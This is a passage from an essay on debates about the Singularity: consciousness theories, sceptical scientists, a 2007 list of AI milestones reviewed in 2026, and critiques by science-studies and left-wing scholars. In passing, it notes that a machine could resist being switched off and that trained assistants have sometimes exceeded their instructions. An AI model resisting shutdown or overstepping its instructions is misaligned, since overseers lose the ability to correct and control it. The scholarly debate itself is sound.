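Koch and Tononi expected someone to build a conscious machine eventually, but they thought people looked for the wrong signs of consciousness. They began by ruling out things it doesn't require. Dreamers are conscious while almost cut off from their senses and unable to move. The patient known as H.M. lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953 but was plainly still conscious. Other patients have lost language or emotion without losing experience. Conversely, Deep Blue played chess better than any person but showed no sign of being conscious.

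They proposed that consciousness depends on integrated information. A photodiode that detects whether a screen is light or dark has two possible states, so its response carries one bit. A person who sees a dark screen also rules out a blue screen, the Statue of Liberty and countless other sights. But having many possible states is not enough for consciousness. A camera with a million two-state photodiodes can record 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> different patterns, yet cutting its sensor into separate diodes would not change what each one does, whereas cutting up a brain would change what its parts do. Tononi's theory measures how conscious any system is by Φ (phi), the amount of information the system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately.

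As a practical test, they suggested showing a machine a picture and asking what was going on. Their example was a frame from the film *Repo Man*, in which one man points a gun and another raises his hands in front of shelves of bottles. A conscious machine should recognise that this is a robbery, probably in a liquor store, and explain why the second man has his hands up. It should do as well as a person on any scene. No program could come close in 2008, and they called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of AI.

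Since about 2023, widely used AI models have been able to describe such a picture and answer questions about it. Few people concluded that this made them conscious, and Koch's own theory implies that it doesn't. In *Proust among the Machines*, Koch (2019) accepted that computers might approach human-level intelligence within our lifetimes, but asked whether they would experience anything. He claimed in the subtitle of his book of the same year that consciousness "Can't Be Computed", according to Communications of the ACM. Φ depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, not on what it calculates, so an ordinary computer chip would have a very low Φ even if it ran a perfect simulation of a brain. The picture test can't measure Φ because it measures only what a machine can do.

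If the theory is true, an uploaded person would talk, remember and make jokes but feel nothing, so uploading would not be the escape from death that some people hope for. In the best reply, Chalmers imagined surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour would never change, and it would be very strange if experience faded away while the person sincerely went on reporting it. Aaronson raised another difficulty in 2014, when he showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a human being. Tononi accepted this consequence of his theory, but most people would probably take it as a reason to reject the theory.

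None of this affects the argument for an intelligence explosion, because a machine does not have to feel anything to design a better machine or to resist being switched off.

### Brooks and the gradual merger

Rodney Brooks of MIT co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and became known for robots that react to their surroundings instead of consulting a symbolic map. Lamis (2007) reports in *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit* that he opened the Singularity Institute's meeting in September 2007 with a talk on how robotics was advancing the technologies singularitarians cared about.

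Brooks (2008), in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, argued that powerful AI would not arrive in a sudden "big bang", because it was already evolving alongside people. He regarded humans as machines, so he saw no obstacle in principle to building others with minds like ours. But he thought of the Singularity as a period in which companies would introduce more capable systems unevenly, for ordinary commercial reasons, and he doubted that human-like AI would arrive before 2030. Meanwhile, people would take more technology into their bodies, as those with cochlear implants already had. On this view, superintelligent machines would never confront unimproved humans, because by then there would be no clear line between people and machines.

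A singularitarian could reply that a partnership need not last. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a good chess player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the programs kept improving until the human partner had little to add. Links between brains and computers have also developed much more slowly than software. The first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, in January 2024, used it to move a cursor, which greatly helps someone who is paralysed but does not increase intelligence. The merger on which Brooks's reassurance depended has hardly begun, though he was right that AI would spread through commercial products.

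Brooks remained a sceptic. In *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, a list of his magazine columns from 2021 and 2022, he sums up one as arguing that everyone is misjudging how far along AI is. More recently he has criticised the enthusiasm for humanoid robots, though a colleague quoted in Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* called the craze "kind of his fault", since Brooks had argued for building such robots in the 1990s. His scepticism has held up better for robots' hands than for language, because robots are still much worse at handling objects than chatbots are at using language.

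### "Many more centuries or millennia"

Scott Aaronson had fewer objections in principle than the other scientists discussed here. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that the Singularity was compatible with the known laws of physics and might happen if humanity survived long enough. Aaronson, who had once worked on AI, said that if forced to guess, he would put human-level AI "many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises.

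His main reason came from his own field, computer science, where researchers can often state a problem exactly and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that somebody would have to answer first, and that nobody can tell at the start how far away a solution is. He added that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. He also saw less need to think about the Singularity himself because a few clever people were already doing so.

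Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as if it were knowledge that AI was far off. Powered flight, he argued, had looked fifty years away or impossible both a hundred years before it was achieved and five years before. This is a good reply to Aaronson's "millennia", but it applies equally to anyone who confidently expects AI within decades. Michael Vassar, who soon afterwards became the Singularity Institute's president, pointed out that very few human goals had ever been reached through centuries of steady work.

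Aaronson also doubted that superintelligent machines would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps every mind above a certain threshold can follow every other mind, though slowly. But a person can carry out the steps of a computation without understanding them. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one fragment of a word. Someone could do these by hand, one every ten seconds, for about 60,000 years and understand the answer no better than when they started.

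Many experts shared Aaronson's view of the timetable. In a sidebar to Koch and Tononi's article, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that the Singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, but said that if it did, people might "go the way of the dinosaurs". The field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reached a similar conclusion. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on long-term AI futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell, who had taught Aaronson. About two dozen researchers, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

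The panel's interim report recorded general scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Some members wanted to reassure the public that such outcomes were unlikely. The panel still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. The report is good evidence of what leading researchers believed, but it is less useful as a forecast because it gave few reasons and no dates or probabilities. The panel also included no one from the Singularity Institute who might have pressed for them.

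Several of these sceptics later changed their views or the focus of their work. Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022 to research AI safety. In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said that language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. He said he had once expected machines to rival people in the remote future, but now feared it could happen soon.

### Stross on what people want

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross, whose novel *Accelerando* is about a Singularity, argued in June 2011 that human-like AI was unlikely because there would be little demand for it. He said people want a machine that does a job without getting bored, having moods or wishing to do something else. If a machine were conscious, switching it off might be murder, and so might deleting the failed earlier versions. He expected regulators to intervene. If people did build machines with a sense of self, they would probably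 make them identify with their owners' interests, so the machines would have no wish to improve themselves. He thought uploading might be possible but expected believers in an immortal soul to fight it bitterly.

Readers who disagreed replied that he had confused intelligence with personality, since Omohundro's chess robot needs no moods to be dangerous. They added that regulations bind only those who obey them, and that religious objections in one country would not stop researchers in another. One reader made the better point that demand for useful machines might lead to general intelligence anyway, because a household assistant that cooks, shops, drives and recognises when its owner is having a heart attack already needs to understand a great deal about the world.

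This is roughly what happened. Companies such as OpenAI openly aim for AGI, and customers pay for general-purpose systems because they don't want a separate program for every task. Stross was partly right about what customers would ask for, since developers train these systems to be obliging assistants, but the training has not always stopped them from exceeding their instructions.

When asked which milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years, Stross suggested good simulations of a neuron and of how the parts of the brain work together. He also said he would start stocking up on canned goods and ammunition if anyone showed him a household robot that could clean a toilet or sew a new hem on a pair of jeans. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms they had not seen before, though not reliably.

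### A list of tests from 2007

In the thread where Fehlinger recommended Dreyfus, an anonymous graduate student known as Utilitarian asked which technical advances would justify substantial work on AI timelines and safety. Utilitarian, who also argued with Fehlinger about fanaticism on the same blog, named six candidates but did not claim that any had been achieved. Fehlinger replied that the first four would be "pretty interesting developments". He did not comment on the fifth, which involved a mouse, and objected to the last.

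| Advance suggested in 2007 | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Translation better than that of nine in ten human translators | Disputed |
| Object recognition better than people's | Met on the standard test |
| Readable proofs of major open problems in mathematics | Probably met, but mathematicians are still checking |
| A medical system that plans and carries out all of a patient's treatment, including surgery | Unmet |
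| A simulated mouse brain that controls a mouse's body as a real one would | Unmet |
| A theory of intelligence, built into a system that most computer scientists expect to match people in every field within five years | Unmet |

*Object recognition* came first. In the standard test, ImageNet, a program sorts photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses for each. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for a person, though the human figure came from one volunteer. Four years later another group photographed household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places, and the leading programs' accuracy fell by 40 percentage points or more on these pictures. Larger models have since recovered most of that loss.

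How well the best systems translate depends on the text. They did so well on ordinary material that the organisers of the field's main annual contest subtitled their 2025 report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Literary translation is harder, and experts in studies up to 2025 generally preferred published human versions. Nobody seems to have compared the best systems with the top tenth of translators across many languages.

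The evidence on *mathematics* is only days old. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, October 2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reports that the manuscripts include a proof of an important special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results without a formal check (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Utilitarian asked for proofs that people could understand, and even a correct Lean proof may be unreadable, so mathematicians still have to judge whether these proofs can be understood.

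Progress in medicine has been piecemeal, and no system takes a patient from diagnosis through surgery to recovery on its own. In 2025 a robot at Johns Hopkins University did the clipping and cutting stage of a gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs without a surgeon's help. That year Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors working without reference books or colleagues solved 20 per cent.

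Simulating a whole mouse brain is further off. In 2025 a large collaboration published a wiring map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A whole mouse brain has some 70 million neurons. Another team simulated about 9 million neurons of mouse cortex on a Japanese supercomputer that year, but simulating that many neurons does not by itself reproduce a mouse's behaviour.

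Utilitarian meant the last item as a reductio ad absurdum. If people wait until most experts agree that human-level AI is five years away, they will have too little time for slow work such as deciding what goals a machine should have. Experts do not agree that it is that close. In a survey that AAAI published in 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, although it uses a demanding definition and its experts have tended to underestimate progress.

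Fehlinger had also argued that nuclear weapons were different because physicists had already established that a bomb was possible when Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939. Utilitarian answered that the human brain shows that intelligence is possible, but admitted that many more engineering steps lay between brains and AI than between fission and a bomb. Utilitarian argued that this uncertainty should reduce the effort in proportion, not eliminate it. If nine in ten new HIV drugs fail, a new one is worth a tenth as much as a certain success. This reasoning holds if someone can estimate the odds, which Fehlinger had declined to do. Waiting for the advances he found interesting would have meant starting in 2015 at the earliest, and perhaps only now.

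Neither camp foresaw that most of this progress would come from large neural networks, which adjust billions of numbers until they predict or act well. Fehlinger had attacked rule-based symbolic programs, while the Singularity Institute had planned to build a "seed AI" that would begin below human intelligence and rewrite its own code until it was above it. Brooks describes the people who made deep learning work as a small band of true believers who laboured in obscurity, and they belonged to neither camp. In its early designs, the institute had expected programmers to write a Friendly goal into a machine they understood, but nobody writes the goals of a trained network, and researchers still cannot reliably read them.

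## What did scholars of science and technology object to?

Most of the computer and brain scientists asked whether anyone could build what the singularitarians predicted. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another, cared more about the effects the predictions were already having. A prediction can have effects even if it never comes true. Officials cited the singularitarians' predictions when they argued for research money, and a growing number of ethicists wrote about machines that did not exist.

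### Two reports on converging technologies

In 2002 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce issued a report called *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Its editors were Mihail Roco, a leading architect of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion who hoped to record people's personalities so that computers could preserve them. They argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were merging. Within about twenty years the combination might give people sharper minds, healthier bodies and direct links between brains and machines, and by the end of the century it might bring world peace. One contributor, Warren Robinett, reasoned that if a mind is data, it could travel to Mars at the speed of light. These transhumanist hopes now appeared in a government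 document that asked for the merging of these technologies to be made a national research priority.

The European Commission set up an expert group, which reported in 2004 with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur. The group wanted public debate to set the goals of research, and it added the social sciences and humanities to the American list of converging fields. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) drew on the group's distinction between engineering *of* the body and mind and engineering *for* them. A lever lets a weak person move a heavy stone, and a railway carries slow bodies quickly, but neither is meant to abolish the body's limits. Nordmann read the American report as saying that people need technology to realise their potential. He thought instead that technology's potential depends on social innovation.

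Nordmann's distinction between enhancement and ordinary technology is less clear than it sounds, because he counted vaccines as ordinary even though a vaccine can change the immune system for years. But the distinction does affect what a government would pay for. He pointed out that enhancement serves one customer at a time, while better infrastructure can serve a whole society.

### How an "if" becomes a "then"

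Nordmann's 2007 paper criticized speculative ethics, by which he meant ethical debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were on its way. For example, if engineers can connect brains directly to machines, someone might use the machines to read people's thoughts, and then society must protect mental privacy. Once people start discussing this urgent problem, they stop asking whether engineers can build such machines, which is only a guess. Opponents of a technology do this as easily as its supporters, because a person who wants to ban mind-reading machines has also accepted that they are coming.

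The same move can create a duty to support research, however remote its chances. Nordmann accepted that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objected when this turned into the claim that anyone who doubts that the research will succeed soon is an accomplice to murder. He named nobody who had put it so crudely. Aubrey de Grey, the best-known campaigner against ageing, had said that he saw no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing, but someone could agree with that and still expect the research to fail.

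Nordmann worried mainly that debates about speculative technologies used up ethical concern, which he called a "scarce and valuable resource" because people can study only so many questions. While ethicists debated thought-reading, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression as soon as they are switched on. The electrodes act on mood as well as movement, and he thought this needed much more attention than thought-reading did. Dale Carrico made a more political version of the same complaint.

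Nordmann also accused Bostrom of shifting the burden of proof. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to take it seriously. He compared the argument to creationists' demand that schools teach their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. Bostrom's claim looks cautious twenty years later, and the comparison was unfair because biologists have overwhelming evidence for evolution, while nobody in 2006 had strong evidence either way about AI in 2050.

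His comparison with global warming was stronger. People had first made sure that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, he wrote, and nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. But people can also prepare sensibly for a distant and uncertain future. In 2008 a Dutch state commission planned the country's defences for a sea-level rise of up to 1.3 metres by 2100, and it looked ahead as far as 2200. The commission had physical models of oceans and ice, however, whereas singularitarians who gave dates relied mostly on extrapolating curves.

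### Why a curve is not evidence

In *Singular Simplicity*, his article for the *Spectrum* issue, Nordmann (2008) gave an example from research on brain–computer interfaces. In 2002, patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute by concentrating hard. Four years later, they could send 40 bits a minute, or five letters. According to the draft minutes of a scientific workshop, this kind of communication might be as fast as speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

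Two measurements are too few to support such a forecast. At eight bits a letter, speech at 150 five-letter words a minute comes to 6,000 bits a minute. If the rate had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have passed that figure in 2012 and been nearly 240 times as fast as speech by 2020. If it had kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year, it would have reached 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about four words. Nordmann added that both calculations leave out what limits the speed, which here was the effort of concentrating. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute. These devices pick up the brain's signals for attempted speech, so the patient no longer has to spell by concentrating. No one could have predicted from the old measurements when that change would come.

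The semiconductor industry had adopted Moore's law as a road map and spent vast sums on keeping to it. The law therefore describes the commitment of one industry, although its decades-long record made it look like stronger evidence. Nordmann saw no reason to expect the same curve in medicine or brain science.

He also doubted that technology as a whole was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. He thought the changes since his birth in 1956 had been smaller. A reader called TomC, who had started out with the same impression, replied with a long list that ran from pocket calculators to MRI scans. Neither man measured the pace of change, since each chose which changes to count. TomC also made the more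 useful point that the case for a self-improving AI did not depend on past acceleration.

### How early should anyone prepare?

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the argument about speculation was a distraction. She thought ethicists should work on whatever would protect or promote the most value, which could include remote possibilities if enough was at stake. Utilitarian had reasoned similarly about HIV drugs. But the comparison works only if an hour spent on the remote problem would do as much good as an hour on a present one, and when nobody knows how a device would work, an hour of ethics may do no good at all. Stakes as large as those in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" would also outweigh almost any doubt.

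Another defence of early work rests on a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they find out, it is too entrenched to change. Anyone who waits for certainty therefore gives up much of their influence. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, adds that Nordmann took anticipation to mean knowledge of what is coming. Many of the scholars who practise it instead write scenarios to show that the outcome is still open.

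The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* gives an example of useful preparation. Researchers warned early that machine-learning programs would discriminate against minorities if organisations used them carelessly, and they proposed ways to measure and reduce the bias. According to the essay, the harm has so far been less severe than readers of that research might have feared, because the warnings worked. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, so the size of their effect is uncertain. Unlike most singularitarians, the researchers were studying programs that already existed.

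In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, conceded that ethics has always used hypothetical cases and has to. But they objected that preparing early for speculative technologies takes attention away from more immediate ones. The ethics of nanotechnology by then had its own journal and more than 100 papers and reports, but few of its ethicists had looked at remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals. Nordmann and Rip recommended that ethicists check the quality of promises before discussing their consequences, and that they write about particular nanotechnologies instead of "nanotechnology". They did not count how many of the papers were speculative, so it is hard to tell how bad the imbalance was. But their first recommendation would help even someone who agreed with Roache, because she also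 needs to know how likely a scenario is. Grunwald, another scholar of technology assessment, later accepted speculation on similar terms. He wanted speculative writers to make clear what kind of knowledge they relied on, and he did not count their work as applied ethics.

Thought-reading, their standard example of a distraction, has become less remote. In 2025 researchers at Stanford decoded sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. They also tested a mental password, which the user must think of before the device will decode anything. Earlier debates about mental privacy may have helped them see the need for this safeguard, but they could design it because they had a real device and knew what it picked up.

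### Does technology choose its own direction?

Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Most scholars of science and technology reject it because they have found that customers, laws and budgets strongly influence which machines people build and how they use them. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid made this objection to Bill Joy's essay in 2000. They pointed out that genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable until the public turned against it.

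Vinge's claim that nobody could prevent the Singularity was determinist in this sense. But the singularitarians were determinists only about whether superintelligence would come, not about what it would do, or they would have had no reason to work on Friendly AI. The examples of technologies that people have refused are also weaker than they seem, because Vinge's argument was about technologies that give an army or company an advantage. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but a cloned child would give no such advantage. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* finds determinism in more recent writing too, since some theorists of AI risk think they can predict the effects of a superintelligence without knowing anything about the society that receives it.

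In his 2014 essay "Transhumanism has never been modern", Richard Jones traced the movement's ideas to British scientists of the 1920s and Russian enthusiasts for space travel. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, imagined people who would give up their bodies and keep their brains alive in machines. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, thought that humanity's common task was to resurrect everyone who had ever lived and then settle them on other planets. Jones saw older religious hopes of a transformed world behind both ideas. In *Against Transhumanism*, an e-book of his essays, he called the movement "technically wrong, ideologically suspect, and damaging to the way we talk about technology". He thought the damage came largely from determinism, because progress depends on what governments and companies choose to pay for, and people who think it inevitable have little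 reason to ask whether they are getting the technologies they need.

The history does not show that the ideas are false, and Bostrom's own account of transhumanism had discussed Bernal openly. The Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco reviewed the e-book and was not much troubled by it. He thought Jones accepted that even the most visionary hopes might eventually come true, which made him a transhumanist of a sort. Prisco said that he, like Jones, did not believe the technologies were imminent. Jones answered that he was "much too much of a miserable git" to join. David Wood also rejected inevitability, arguing in *Transcending Politics* (2018) that politics would have to steer technology towards good outcomes.

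These replies work for Prisco and Wood but not for Kurzweil. In 2008, when commenters on Soft Machines disowned Kurzweil's "Moore's law determinism", Jones asked what critics could do except address the movement's most prominent spokesman. That was a fair question for someone writing in a magazine, but a critic who wants to show that the ideas are wrong must also answer the people who hold more careful versions of them.

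### Can information do without a body?

Robinett's traveller to Mars is a good example of what the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles had criticised in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She began with the roboticist Hans Moravec's scenario of a robot surgeon copying a brain into a computer layer by layer. She asked how anyone had come to think that a mind could leave its body, and found part of the answer in the mathematics of communication.

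In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined the information in a message by how improbable the message is. If its probability is *p*, it carries

−log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits.

In Claude Shannon's theory of information, a message that settles which of two equally likely things has happened carries one bit, whether it reports a coin toss or a death. Shannon left out meaning on purpose, because a telephone company has to transmit every message equally well. His formula also gives the same answer whether ink, sound or electric current carries the message. Katherine Hayles argued that other people then mistook this useful abstraction for a description of the world. They came to think of information as something that exists apart from any material, and of the body as a container that the mind could do without. But information always exists in some physical form, and Hayles thought that the human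 body gives human intelligence much of its character.

A believer in uploading can accept that information needs a physical form. Robinett's traveller would need a machine on Mars to run on, which would be the new body. A mind could therefore need a body without needing its original one. Hayles's argument is stronger as a warning about what a copy might leave out. Hormones, the gut and the immune system all affect how people feel and think, so a scan of the brain's wiring alone might produce someone quite different. Engineers could try to simulate those too, but they would first have to find out which matter. Language models work without a body, although they learned from text written by people who had bodies.

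### Do warnings about the future crowd out present harms?

Nordmann's complaint came up again after the release of ChatGPT. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the risks AI already posed. By then social scientists could test whether talk of doomsday displaces concern about present risks.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they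 would matter. The distraction hypothesis predicts that people who read about extinction will give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group does.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier study | Change in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

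Only the first figure, a rise, is statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses. The drop of 0.42 narrowly missed significance (*P* = 0.051), but it did not appear in the third and largest study. The extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but respondents still thought immediate harms more likely.

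This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses, but it is weaker evidence against Nordmann, because participants rated each kind of harm separately and could raise one score without lowering another. An ethicist who spends a year on mind-reading, however, cannot spend the same year on deep-brain stimulation, and a parliamentary committee's time is also limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

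In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at what politicians did. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence mostly does not support the distraction argument, though they concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the examples are matters of public record. They show that politicians went on dealing with present harms, but not whether politicians would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Testing that would require comparing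 otherwise similar governments or funders that heard different amounts of such talk.

Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public action on AI, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that the results support this. They sought the best way to mobilise people and did not measure whether concern about one risk reduces concern about another. But if they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have their own practical reason to talk about present harms.

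## What did critics on the left object to?

Nordmann worried that speculation about the future used up people's attention. Critics on the left added that it served the wrong people, because talk of superintelligent machines and endless life drew the public away from politics and left decisions about technology to experts and investors. Dale Carrico, who wrote the blog Amor Mundi, argued this at the greatest length. He taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and from 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of James Hughes's Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Many of the people he attacked were therefore his colleagues, and Hughes was a close friend.

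### Three promises

Carrico called his target superlativity, meaning near-religious promises that technology will bring superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance. He did not mean predictions of big changes, which he thought few people would dispute. He considered talk superlative when it treated technology as something that acts by itself and gave it a "sublime significance".

In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) matched each promise with an attribute of God and with a goal that people already work toward together.

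| Promise | Attribute it stands in for | What it displaces |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Omniscience | Warranted knowledge, meaning claims that people have tested and can defend |
| Superlongevity | Omnipotence | Consensual healthcare, meaning treatment that people can get and freely accept |
| Superabundance | Omnibenevolence | Commonwealth, meaning shared resources and public investment |

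Carrico thought each promise got its emotional appeal from the second column and its plausibility from the third. For example, someone who hopes to live for a thousand years has an old wish to escape death. But any extra years will come from medicine, which depends on research budgets, hospitals and patients' consent. These may seem too dull to bother with beside the promise. The middle row is the least convincing, since a person could live for ever without being able to do much. Carrico later replaced superlongevity with "supercapacitation", a general increase in people's powers.

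He also considered the promises incoherent. He wrote that theologians had never reconciled God's attributes, because a being free to do anything could hardly know everything in advance. This is a fair objection to anyone who promises literal immortality or unlimited wealth, but not to more careful claims. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person without knowing everything, and a person could live to 300 without being omnipotent.

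In an article that the IEET published that autumn, Carrico reduced his case to five charges. In plain words, he held that superlative talk

1. is so unrealistic and sensational that it disrupts urgent public debate about science and technology;
2. inflames the irrational fears and fantasies about power that technology arouses anyway;
3. encourages faith-like groups and movements based on identity, which harm their members and endanger democracy;
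4. spreads elitist, alarmist and escapist attitudes that suit people who already hold power, whatever politics its advocates profess; and
5. shows in an extreme form how irrational and authoritarian ordinary talk of "global development" and "technoscientific progress" already is.

The first charge is partly that stories about extinction make the public forget present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of this. The fourth is harder to test because its last clause implies that a socialist who writes about superintelligence helps the powerful as much as a libertarian does. One could look instead at who supports which laws. In 2024, fear of very capable machines led California's legislature to pass a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. But some of the same companies have raised enormous sums by promising AGI, so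 talk of such machines can evidently help either powerful companies or those who want to regulate them.

### Tarleton's technical question

Nick Tarleton, a young newcomer to the movement, made the best objection to Carrico in September 2007. In *Still More on Superlativity*, he argued that Carrico ignored how much a small group might do on its own with AGI or molecular nanotechnology. How likely such a group was to succeed was, he said, largely a technical question that criticising singularitarians' language could not answer. He accepted that religious-sounding claims are usually false, but added that reality is "under no obligation" to follow this rule. He thought that if superintelligence had a reasonable chance of arriving within a few decades and would change everything, it deserved more than the almost nonexistent effort it was getting.

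Carrico replied that medieval monks could have had a highly technical debate about how many angels fit on a pinhead, with clever participants and real insights, and an outsider could still judge its worth without joining in. He was more interested in the effects superlative talk already had. He thought its images and assumptions simplified complicated choices, fed both consumer hype and militarism, and persuaded people that ordinary citizens had nothing useful to contribute. Each time he raised this, his opponents asked him about engineering, which moved the discussion back to the distant future. He thought even a small movement could do harm. In his view, free-market fundamentalism had never been popular either, yet its advocates had reshaped the world.

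Both men were right about their own question. Whether a machine is possible doesn't depend on why people want it, and a forecast can do harm whether or not it is true. But people deciding how much effort to put into superintelligence need both answers. Carrico refused to discuss feasibility until singularitarians showed that they knew what "intelligent" meant. He then wrote, in the comments on *The Superlative Summary*, that two routes to superintelligence were "sufficiently close to zero probability" that comparing them was pointless. His complaint that the subject wasted people's time depended heavily on this estimate, for which he gave little argument.

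Tarleton's main example has not proved right so far, because the leading AI systems come from companies that spend billions of dollars, not from small groups with modest resources. Tarleton wrote that people's motives deserve more attention when a technology needs a state or a huge corporation behind it. By that standard, Carrico's questions about who pays and who decides have become more relevant to AI than they were in 2007. Tarleton also foresaw that smaller groups might take over a technology that others had developed at great expense. Something like this happens when a company lets anyone download a model.

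Carrico offered few examples of present harm in 2007, but gave better ones in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013). He wrote that American senators quoted futurists on longer lives when they wanted to raise the retirement age, although people who worked for a living were not gaining years at anything like that rate. The figures support his second point. Hilary Waldron of the US Social Security Administration found in 2007 that over about thirty years, life expectancy for 65-year-old men had risen by six years in the top half of earners and by 1.3 years in the bottom half. It is much less clear that futurists influenced the policy. Congress voted in 1983 to raise the retirement age gradually to 67, before the first issue of *Extropy* appeared.

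In the same essay, Carrico argued that there is no such thing as "technology" in general, only particular tools and techniques, some of which are advancing while others stall. He similarly argued that anyone who calls something an "enhancement" should say whom it enhances, for what purpose, and what is lost. A school that trains pupils to do well in compulsory exams, for example, may leave them less critical and less sociable. This advice is useful whatever one thinks of transhumanism, and much easier to apply than the five charges.

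### Is politics a better use of time?

Tarleton had also argued that a person could be justified in working on AI and leaving politics alone, because politics already had plenty of people. Jim Fehlinger thought this showed what was wrong with the movement. He asked sarcastically why anyone would work for civil rights or universal healthcare if the Singularity was about to give everybody everything. He recalled a prominent singularitarian, whom he did not name, advising others to vote Republican in 2000 because the party would keep money flowing to the people who would build the Singularity.

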